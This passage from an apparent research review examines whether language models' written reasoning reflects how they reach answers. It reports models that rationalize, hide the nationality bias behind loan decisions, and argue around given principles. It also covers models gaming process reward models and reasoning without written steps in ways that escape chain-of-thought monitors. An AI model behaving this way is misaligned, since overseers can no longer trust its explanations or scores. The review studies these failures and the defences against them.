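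The same study compared training stages. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the pass rate was 65.9% for the base model, 61.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 50.9% for a version also trained with reinforcement learning. For MiMo-7B, a model from Xiaomi, the rates were 59.3%, 60.1% and 46.3%. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to rewards that depend on the format and the final answer but not on whether the reasoning supports that answer. Olmo 3's standard training includes DPO between the last two stages, so its drop may partly reflect preference training.

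DPO can also raise accuracy without making answers depend more on the written steps. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) used DPO to train models to follow edited intermediate steps. On one task, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but its rate of following the edits went from 31% to 29%. The rate rose on other tasks. Even so, higher scores on such tests need not mean more faithful reasoning. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) applied DPO to faithfulness scores and examined the responses whose scores rose most. Some of these gains came from rationalization or shorter responses.

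### Disrupting the explanation but not the answer

*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MATCHA, a method that edits the question instead of the reasoning. It searches for small changes that leave a model's answer correct but make its reasoning wrong. The model gives its answer before its reasoning.

One version of MATCHA inserts random tokens, about a fifth as many as the question already has, and then replaces some of them with more disruptive ones. It chooses the replacements by calculating how each would affect

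$$L = L_c - \lambda L_a,$$

where *L_c* measures how much the model's predictions for the reasoning have changed, *L_a* measures the same for the answer, and λ balances their lengths. A high value means that the reasoning has changed a lot and the answer only a little. The other version leaves the text alone and slightly shifts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the question's tokens inside the model.

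In one example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. After the method inserted fragments such as "amps-bal" into the question, a DeepSeek model still answered 16, even though in its reasoning it counted "Amps-bal" as a fourth person with 2 balloons and reached 18.

The researchers tested five models on two sets of mathematics problems and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. These are the average results for questions that each model had first answered correctly:

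| Model | Inserted tokens: right answer, wrong reasoning | Inserted tokens: wrong answer | Shifted embeddings: right answer, wrong reasoning | Shifted embeddings: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 13.7% | 30.2% | 15.2% | 55.5% |
| Mistral, 7B | 11.9% | 42.1% | 7.1% | 15.7% |
| Zephyr, 7B | 11.3% | 50.1% | 5.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 3.7% | 42.2% | 8.8% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 11.1% | 46.7% | 15.2% | 54.8% |

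The changes made the answer wrong more often than they spoiled only the reasoning, so the answers were not especially robust. Shifting embeddings on StrategyQA produced the highest rates of right answers with wrong reasoning, 24–33%. But the models' answers were wrong 49–58% of the time in those tests, about what guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions, so many of the right answers may have been luck.

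Two other results are reasons for caution. Inserting random tokens without any search produced right answers with wrong reasoning 10.0% of the time for Llama 3 on GSM8K, compared with 14.7% for the full method. GPT-3.5's judgments of the reasoning also matched people's only about 80% of the time, which leaves a lot of room for error when the effect is this small.

Jiang and colleagues present the results as evidence that correct answers often hide rationalizations. But the models answered first, so the reasoning could not have produced the answer in any of these cases. The experiment shows that an explanation written after an answer can go wrong without the answer changing, which is a form of decoupling. It doesn't test whether a chain of thought written before an answer drives that answer. It also doesn't compare models before and after preference training, though a developer could run it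 on both versions.

### Predicting other answers from the explanation

An explanation should also help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. Chen and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability, and measured it in the study with the BLT question. They had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Readers then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it did not. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the answer that the reader expected:

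$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o(x')\big],$$

where *C* is the set of remaining questions, *h*(*x*′) is the reader's prediction and *o*(*x*′) is the model's answer.

On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. On a task of choosing the better of two responses, precision was 85–93%, with GPT-4 replacing the human readers. To check the measure, the researchers forced a model to explain the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect an explanation that doesn't match the model's behavior.

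More plausible explanations were hardly any more precise, so the measure is useful for testing preference training. A developer could have readers rate explanations from before and after training and use them to predict the model's answers. If the ratings rise but the predictions don't improve, training has made the explanations more convincing without making them more informative about the model. Some readers should make predictions without an explanation, because common knowledge may be enough to guess many answers.

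High precision still doesn't show how the model reached its answer, because a model could follow a stated rule consistently for some other reason. Precision also depends on which related questions the language models write, and they may miss the ones that would expose an inconsistency.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method to longer responses, whose exact text a reader can't predict. They broke each explanation into separate points and checked how many appeared in the model's response to a new input. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, its summary of a report on the Olympic opening ceremony should mention the ceremony. In the human evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81–0.89 for news summaries but 0.51–0.59 for medical suggestions.

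The medical result is less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo also broke up the explanations, and it did this correctly for only 57% of the medical ones, compared with 96% of the news ones. Only 52 of the 90 new medical questions fit the explanation well enough to use. Medical advice should also change when a patient adds a relevant detail. If a patient with chest pain during exercise mentions a new high-caffeine supplement, the model should stop suggesting a longer warm-up and ask about the supplement, even though its earlier explanation didn't predict this.

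### When the reasoning leaves out the real cause

A model's reasoning can drive its answer without revealing what determined it. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study posted online, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to approve every loan application from a Canadian and reject every one from an American. It used reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, not preference training. The model wrote its reasoning before each recommendation, but the reward depended only on the format and the recommendation.

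After training, the model's recommendations followed nationality 99.5% of the time, but the share of responses that mentioned nationality rose only from 42.8% to 43.9%. The mentions were usually in a summary of the applicant's details, and the model never gave nationality as a reason. In two applications identical except for nationality, the model called the same $1,090 gap between income and expenses a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of high risk for the American.

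The researchers then took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application and kept the original reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, or 75% when the model could add more reasoning before its recommendation. By the standard of the editing tests, this reasoning mostly controlled the answer. But nationality had determined what the reasoning said, so it was still a rationalization. Editing tests can show whether the reasoning affects the answer, but not what produced the reasoning. Changing the nationality and having the model reason from scratch exposes the bias.

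A judge that reads one response at a time can miss this kind of rationalization. In another run, the researchers trained the model to approve applicants whose expenses exceeded their income and reject the others. The model's reasoning often discussed net income, so the judge concluded that it had stated the real cause of its decision. But the model called a small surplus too small to support a loan in some responses and a small deficit too small to matter in others, a contradiction that can be seen only by comparing responses.

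A model's failure to mention an influence isn't always evidence of unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites a warning from Zaman and Srivastava that testing whether a model mentions a hint in its prompt can exaggerate unfaithfulness. The loan case is stronger evidence because nationality decided nearly every recommendation. Still, the study used one model, and earlier training may have discouraged that model from citing nationality. When the researchers trained it on other attributes, it cited some more often and others less often. It tended to cite an attribute more if citing it was already correlated with correct recommendations before training.

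One commenter suggested that the model chooses its recommendation when it reads the nationality, writes reasons to match, and then relies on those reasons as a record of its choice. This would explain why most recommendations stayed the same after the switch. The outputs alone can't confirm it, but probes of the model's activations might show whether the model chose before it began reasoning.

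## Testing from a model's internals whether the answer came first

In the loan experiment, the outputs couldn't show whether the recommendation was fixed before the model wrote its reasons. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for the answer inside the model just before the reasoning starts, then alter what they find and see whether the answer changes.

### How probes and steering work

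Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as whether the model will answer yes or no.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built a simple probe of this kind. They gave models yes-or-no questions followed by "Let's think step by step:" and recorded the activations at the final colon, before the model had written anything. They then let the model reason and answer, sorted the recordings by the final answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

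$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

The score for a new question is the cosine similarity between its activations and *w*, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (4, 2) before a yes and (2, 4) before a no. Then *w* is (2, −2). A new question with activations (5, 3) scores 0.24, which suggests yes, and one with (3, 4) scores −0.14, which suggests no.

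A probe can find information that the model never uses. Activation steering tests for this by adding a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model writes:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w.$$

With α = 1, the activations (3, 4) become (5, 2), which the probe classifies as yes. If the model's answer also changes to yes, the direction affects the answer rather than merely correlating with it.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

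Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports was plausible. For each task, the researchers built the probe on 500 questions and tested it on another 500. They shuffled the order of the options so that the probe had to predict the answer's meaning rather than its letter.

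They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a version edited to imply the opposite answer, using 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. These are averages over the five models:

| Task | Accuracy without → with reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
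|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% → 80% | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social norms | 86% → 86% | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 72% → 82% | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 69% → 78% | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |

The probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly on anachronisms and social norms, where reasoning hardly raised accuracy. It did worst on logical deduction, where the models probably worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

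The anachronism results also show that an early answer can still change. The models mostly gave the same answer without their reasoning, but they usually changed it when the researchers supplied reasoning against it.

### Changing the answer by steering

For the steering test, Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and pushed the activations toward the wrong answer along *w*. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions perpendicular to *w*. Pushing along *w* changed more answers than random pushes did for every model and task. The random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, which is what guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions. The gap was widest for the two largest models, because random pushes changed fewer of their answers.

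Some models then wrote reasoning to fit the new answer. One had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible, but after a push toward yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases the reasoning stayed true but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

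Incoherent reasoning was more common than neat rationalization, though. An LLM judge classified the reasoning behind the changed answers, and the researchers rechecked a random sample of 200 classifications. In the judge's original labels for that sample, 54% of the responses were incoherent, meaning they made false claims that didn't even support the new answer. Another 24% used false claims that did support it, and 20% used true claims that didn't. Incoherent responses became more common with stronger steering, so part of the incoherence reflects damage from the steering itself.

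The researchers also steered every token the model wrote, including the answer, so the steering may have partly changed the choice of "yes" or "no" directly rather than through an earlier belief. The invented facts suggest that steering affected the reasoning too, but in that case the altered reasoning may have helped change the answer. Stopping the steering just before the answer would help separate these effects.

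The results were weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Its probes were much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning. But they tested only one reasoning model, and the steering method may also have suited it badly.

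### An early answer may be only a guess

An accurate probe doesn't show that the model ignored its reasoning. Suppose a model's first guess on an easy yes-or-no question is right 95% of the time, and it then works out the answer from scratch, again with 95% accuracy. If its errors in the two steps are unrelated, the guess and the final answer will match in

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$$

of cases, even though the guess had no effect on the answer. If the first guess were right only 70% of the time, they would match in 68% of cases.

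A probe may also pick up a feature of the question that goes with the right answer. "Iwo Jima" and "iPhone" in one sentence are strong evidence of an anachronism, whether or not the model's answer is already fixed. When Cox and colleagues translated their probe directions into words, they often got general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answers to particular questions. This explanation fits the logic results, where Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, rising from 65% to 90%, but also had the highest probe AUC, 0.878. Its final answers may have been easier to predict because more of them were right.

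The useful cases are those where the early answer is wrong. In the example, independent reasoning would correct 95% of wrong guesses, while a model that always defended its guess would correct none. To find these cases, researchers should train the probe on the model's immediate answers, because a probe trained on final answers learns to predict those instead.

Writing the reasons after the answer may do no harm when the early answer is right. A model that has stored the fact that the iPhone came decades after Iwo Jima can explain this correctly without needing the explanation to reach the answer. The explanation still misleads anyone who takes it as a record of how the model found the answer, and writing the reasons afterwards becomes dangerous when the early answer is wrong.

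### Detecting the influence of a hint

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for answers that came from a hint in the prompt. They gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. They asked each question once without a hint, then with a hint toward each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already filled in as the model's own, or a tag in the prompt's metadata.

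If a model chose B without a hint and C with a hint toward C, the researchers labeled its reasoning as motivated. If it chose C both times, the hint hadn't changed the answer. For the expert and metadata hints, they left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

They trained probes on the activations just before and just after the reasoning. Their main probe was nonlinear and learned which directions in the activations mattered most, then classified each case by its similarity to labeled examples. For comparison, GPT-5-nano read the full prompt, hint, reasoning and answer, and rated how likely the hint was to have changed the answer.

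| Detector | What it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early probe | Activations before any reasoning | About as accurate as GPT-5-nano |
| Late probe | Activations at the end of the reasoning | More accurate than GPT-5-nano, with a smaller lead for Llama than for Qwen and Gemma |
| GPT-5-nano | The complete text | Baseline |

This comparison covered only responses that had followed the hint. When the early probe also had to rule out cases in which the model would resist the hint, its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82, which is well above chance but too low to judge individual cases reliably.

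The comparison gives the probes an advantage. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe for each model, test and type of hint, on hundreds or thousands of questions, while GPT-5-nano had only written instructions. A larger model might do better than GPT-5-nano. The labels also correlate with correctness, since the hinted option is usually right when the model would have chosen it anyway and usually wrong when the model switches to it because of the hint. A probe that detects whether the hinted option is right could therefore separate many of the cases without detecting rationalization.

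Another probe predicted which option the hint had named. For Qwen3-8B on exam questions with an expert's hint, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle to close to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. The model may have returned to the hint as it approached its answer. But the probe could also identify the hinted option when the model didn't follow the hint, so the probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the model used it. The researchers did not test this by steering the models.

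### Motivated reasoning without a reward for reasoning

As the loan experiment showed, training can produce rationalization even when nobody rewards it. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer, for example, a reward now over a larger one later, or a safe option over a risky one. They also trained it to prefer the opposite choices and, separately, to comply with harmful requests.

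The model wrote its reasoning before each answer. When it had to choose between options, its response scored 1 if it recommended the favored option and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for bad formatting. For harmful requests, another copy of Llama rated how fully the response complied. Neither score depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

The method Howe and Carroll call reinforcement learning closely resembles preference training. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the researchers labeled the highest-scoring one "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected". They then trained the model on these with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from responses marked as good or bad. KTO trains on whole responses, so the reasoning in a chosen response became more likely along with its answer.

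The researchers then gave the trained model written principles that called for the opposite behavior. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and made more arguments for departing from them. In one test, the principles favored the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate option and argued that it might not need the delayed one in a year. Models trained toward safe choices and models trained toward risky ones both interpreted the principles to support what they had learned. Monitoring models that read such reasoning can approve answers they would otherwise have flagged.

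Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale of 1 to 5. Its rating was within one point of an author's rating on 46 of 50 responses. The main prompt for the choice tasks may have increased the effect, since it included an instruction to state which answer seemed correct before going through the principles. With a stricter prompt, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

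Training clearly changed the answers in this study, and the reasoning changed to defend them. This differs from a run in which the rationale improves but the answers stay the same. The study also didn't examine activations, so it doesn't show when the model settled on its answer. Howe and Carroll point out that motivated reasoning can even be faithful, if the model actually reaches its answer through a biased argument.

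### Models trained to rationalize

Nobody knows for certain which ordinary responses are rationalizations, so for *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), Liu, Williams-King and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think to produce them. They put the correct answer in the prompt and trained the model to write plausible reasoning for it, using 5,000 problems for each of three tasks: rearranging binary strings, calculating dates and finding the largest connected area in a grid. Another model had solved fewer than 20% of these problems without reasoning and more than 90% with it.

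Their necessity score compares *p*, the probability that the model gives its answer after its reasoning, with *q*, the probability that it gives the same answer when told not to reason:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\log p - \log q}{-(\log p + \log q)}.$$

The score is 0 if reasoning doesn't change the probability of an answer, and 0.96 if it raises the probability from 1% to 90%. As training continued, the rationalizing model's scores fell further below their starting level than those of a model trained on the same reasoning without the answers. The researchers had predicted this difference.

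The test was easier than real cases would be. The rationalizing model still had the correct answer in its prompt when the researchers told it not to reason, so it could copy the answer. A model that has formed its own early guess has no answer in its prompt to copy. The formula can also exaggerate small effects, because it depends on the ratio of the two logarithms. Reasoning that raises an answer's probability from 99% to 99.9% scores 0.82, although it would almost never change the answer.

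The researchers built two other faulty models for comparison. One wrote its reasoning in a code, and paraphrasing the reasoning exposed the fault. The other wrote about an unrelated problem before answering, and swapping in different irrelevant text exposed that fault. Because different tests exposed different faults, a low necessity score can indicate rationalization in particular, at least in models built to show one fault at a time.

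Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much a known answer influences each step of the writing. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking a question and a finished answer and had it write reasoning that led to the answer. They then compared the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

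$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - H(r_t \mid x, a, r_{<t})\Big],$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *T* is the number of tokens in the reasoning. A high value means that knowing the answer made the reasoning much more predictable.

When Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, its reasoning shared fewer words with the answer, but the answer's influence on the reasoning rose. So a rationale can look more like a derivation while depending more on a conclusion fixed in advance. Measuring this influence requires a known answer, so the measure alone can't show whether a model has settled on an answer it hasn't stated.

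### Reasoning that models don't write down

Recent models can do much more without written reasoning than the small ones in these experiments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026, based on its tests of models before release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times estimate how difficult the problems are, not how long the models took.

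Pretraining seems to be an important source of the ability to reason without a chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models are better at this when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture also helped.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. AISI found that recent models could more often leave out specified content when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. In March 2026, OpenAI had found that control was poor and fell with more post-training. The effect may therefore depend on the model and the kind of training.

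A model that can solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning may still use written reasoning when it produces it. But models could now have the answer before they start writing on a wider range of questions, so a long, difficult-looking derivation is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model needed those steps.

### Comparing probes before and after preference training

None of these studies compares early-answer probes before and after preference training. The probe that Wen and colleagues tried on their RLHF model looked for flawed code, not early answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) comes closer, since it adds a training stage meant to make the chain of thought more informative about what the model will do. On three benchmarks, this stage helped both text monitors and activation probes predict the model's behavior. But it was not preference training, and the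 probes did not test whether the answer came before the reasoning.

Olmo 3 would suit the missing experiment because its versions from before and after DPO share the same pretraining, so pretraining couldn't explain a difference between them. Researchers would need to train a separate probe for each version, since DPO may change how the model represents answers. As with the editing tests, they would also have to account for any gain in accuracy, since early guesses and final answers match more often when more of both are right.

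Wrong early answers would again be the most useful. Suppose that on 200 questions, the model starts with the same wrong answer before and after DPO, and that before DPO its reasoning corrects 120 of them. If it still corrects about 120 afterwards, while readers find the new rationales more convincing, DPO has improved the presentation without making the reasoning better at correcting wrong first answers. If it corrects only 80, the model has become more likely to keep its first answer. If it corrects 160, the reasoning has become more useful, even if a probe can still read the first answer before the model writes anything.

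## Rewarding correct steps and correct reasons

An outcome reward gives the same score for factoring *x*² = 5*x* as for dividing by *x* when both lead to the right answer. Developers can instead reward the steps themselves or, when no answer key exists, train the reward model to give sound reasons for its verdicts. Both approaches have improved reasoning in experiments, but they rely on a grader of reasoning, and a model can learn to get high scores from that grader even when its reasoning is unsound.

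### Right answers with faulty steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on answers with feedback on reasoning in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. In the outcome-based version, the model started from five worked examples, wrote many solutions to each problem, and learned from those that reached the right answer. In the process-based version, it imitated full solutions written by people.

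At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. People then checked the steps of 200 correctly answered problems per model.

| Training | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers rewarded | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions imitated | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
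| Right answers rewarded | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions imitated | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions imitated | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With a majority vote, the two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, but the outcome-trained model used faulty steps to reach right answers much more often. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day. It then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and reached the right answer, 12.

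The size of the difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. When both raters had to find an error, the rate was 8% for the outcome-trained model and 5% for the process-trained model. When one rater was enough, the rates were 32% and 18%. The process-trained model was also trained on thousands of human solutions, so some of its advantage may come from good examples rather than from feedback on steps.

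A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right also reduced the rate of faulty steps, from 11.4% to 4.4%. Its predictions matched people's labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a reward model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. For example, an assistant rated on user satisfaction might raise its ratings by manipulating people.

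### How steps get their labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. To train one, Uesato and colleagues had people compare a language model's solution with a reference solution and mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the right solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every later step counted as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

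Developers can use the scores to choose among finished solutions, as in the last row of the table, or to choose each step as the model writes. For the second method, the researchers had the model propose 96 candidates for each step and keep the one with the highest score. They then trained the model on the resulting solutions. After this training, 12.9% of its answers were wrong and 3.8% of its right answers had faulty reasoning, about the same as after reinforcement learning with the answer-trained reward model (12.7% and 3.4%).

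On harder problems, step labels had a clearer advantage. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used 800,000 human labels for solutions to MATH problems and found that process supervision beat outcome supervision. The best system solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems.

Human labels are expensive because someone has to read every step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports an average of 7.1 steps per solution in one standard benchmark and 13.4 in another. Many developers therefore use Monte Carlo estimation, which *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes. A model continues the solution many times from one step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75. The OmegaPRM method saves computation by using binary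 search to find the first error.

Monte Carlo estimation measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is valid. For example, dividing by *x* is an invalid step when finding the larger root of *x*² = 5*x*, but it scores close to 1 because nearly every continuation gives 5. A valid first step on a hard problem may score close to 0 because the model can't finish the solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by the Qwen team, found that reward models trained on human labels were best at finding errors, although they had the least data. Those trained on an LLM judge's labels came next, and those trained on Monte Carlo labels did worst.

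Recent work extends step checking beyond short calculations. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier to find flaws in mathematical proofs, and uses a second check, called meta-verification, to catch reported flaws that don't exist. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies process rewards to models that look up information as they reason. Its reward model has to check that each step is logical and that the retrieved passages support it.

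Other researchers replace the learned grader with a program where they can. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation has rules for what kinds of input and output it allows, and a program checks every step against these rules. This requires no step labels, and there is no learned grader for the model to exploit. But the check can confirm only that a step has the right form, so a model can still choose the wrong operation.

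### Step scores without an answer check

A model can earn a reward based only on step scores without solving the problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, using two public process reward models in separate runs.

With a reward model from Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With one from Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The researchers scored each solution by its worst step, and this sentence makes no mathematical claim that could be marked wrong.

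They then tested how much of the gain with the Skywork model came from wording. They rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems, keeping the mathematics the same. The average reward had been 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The share of the gain that depended on wording was therefore

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} = 43\%.$$

The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but the model still solved almost none of the problems it trained on. They were far too hard for such a small model, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. For a stronger model, solving the problems might have been the easier way to raise its reward.

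The usual remedy is to keep the final answer in the reward. In its second stage of training, *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses

$$R = \begin{cases} Q & \text{if the final answer is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where *Q* is a score for the quality of the reasoning, based on an LLM judge's notes. A solution that factors *x*² = 5*x* can then earn more than one that divides by *x*, provided that the judge notices the difference, while a fluent wrong solution earns nothing.

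*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares step scores only among solutions with the same outcome. A wrong solution can score better than other wrong solutions, but fluent steps can't raise the average reward for wrong solutions. Models trained this way were more accurate than models trained on answers alone across five sets of mathematics problems.

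### Grading a judge's reasons

Most preference training concerns questions with no answer key. Developers who use a generative reward model for this training usually train it on whether its verdict matches a person's. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University measured whether the model's reasons also match the person's.

The researchers started with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose between two responses and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, leaving out repetition and general praise. The model being tested listed its reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another language model scored, from 0 to 1, how well each reason matched each of the expert's points. A reason had to identify the same specific problem to get a high score.

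As in RIGHTDIFF, which also grades a judge's reasons, each reason could count toward only one human point. Rationale consistency is the average share of human points that the model recovered:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k},$$

where *H_k* is the number of human points in case *k*, and *S_k* is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching gives. The tested models each listed the same number of reasons, so a longer list couldn't raise the score.

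In one case, a user wanted short advertisements for a game called Tips. The expert preferred response B because response A left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the length limit, but noted that B missed the requested idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The reasons o3 gave covered three of the expert's four points. Those o3-mini gave covered none of them and were instead B's emoji, its clear labels and a heading that stated the length limit.

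Across 19 models, the highest scores were only about 0.4. Scores were almost identical whether a Qwen model or DeepSeek-R1 did the matching.

The researchers then trained generative reward models with a product of two rewards, again as in RIGHTDIFF:

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}.$$

*R*_verdict is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. *R*_reasons is the average precision, which is higher when matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose the human made four points, and the model's first and third reasons each match one. The share of reasons so far that match is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the two matches came fourth and fifth, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16.

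For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the verdict reward alone.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Reasons × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with human reasons, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Match with human reasons, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The two training runs had nearly identical verdict rewards throughout, so the models learned to choose about equally well, but their reasons increasingly differed. Verdict-only training replaced specific evidence with statements such as "Response B is more detailed." Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model often picked a winner first and then praised it. That would be rationalization, but readers can't tell from the text alone whether the verdict came before the reasons. The figures for one-sided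 praise also depend on labels from DeepSeek-R1.

This agrees with the RIGHTDIFF results, but the reference reasons here came from people instead of a language model. In creative writing, which the Qwen team tested with a separate group of annotators, the combined reward mainly prevented the decline and barely improved on the untrained model.

Better reasons also came with more accurate verdicts on unfamiliar tests. A 30-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 87.1% on RM-Bench with the combined reward and 84.9% with the verdict reward. On JudgeBench, which has difficult questions about knowledge and reasoning, its accuracy was 82.0% and 75.7%, respectively.

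The researchers also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. Multiplying the two rewards removes the incentive for this, because a wrong verdict earns nothing. It still doesn't ensure that the verdict depends on the reasons. A model could choose the longer response, then list the usual objections, and earn the full reward whenever the longer response was the right choice.

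Faithfulness concerns how the model reached its verdict, so matching human reasons is not the same thing. Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that behaves well to hide different goals, and this experiment gives no evidence of such goals.

The training reward also has a loophole. Adding reasons to the end of the list can raise the average precision but never lower it, so the reward doesn't penalize a model for listing as many objections as it can. RIGHTDIFF closes the loophole by ignoring statements beyond a set number.

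Finally, the researchers used both reward models in RLHF and tested the resulting language models on Arena-Hard v2, where an LLM judge compares responses.

| Reward model used in RLHF | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | 41.1% | 12.6% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 62.0% | 19.1% |
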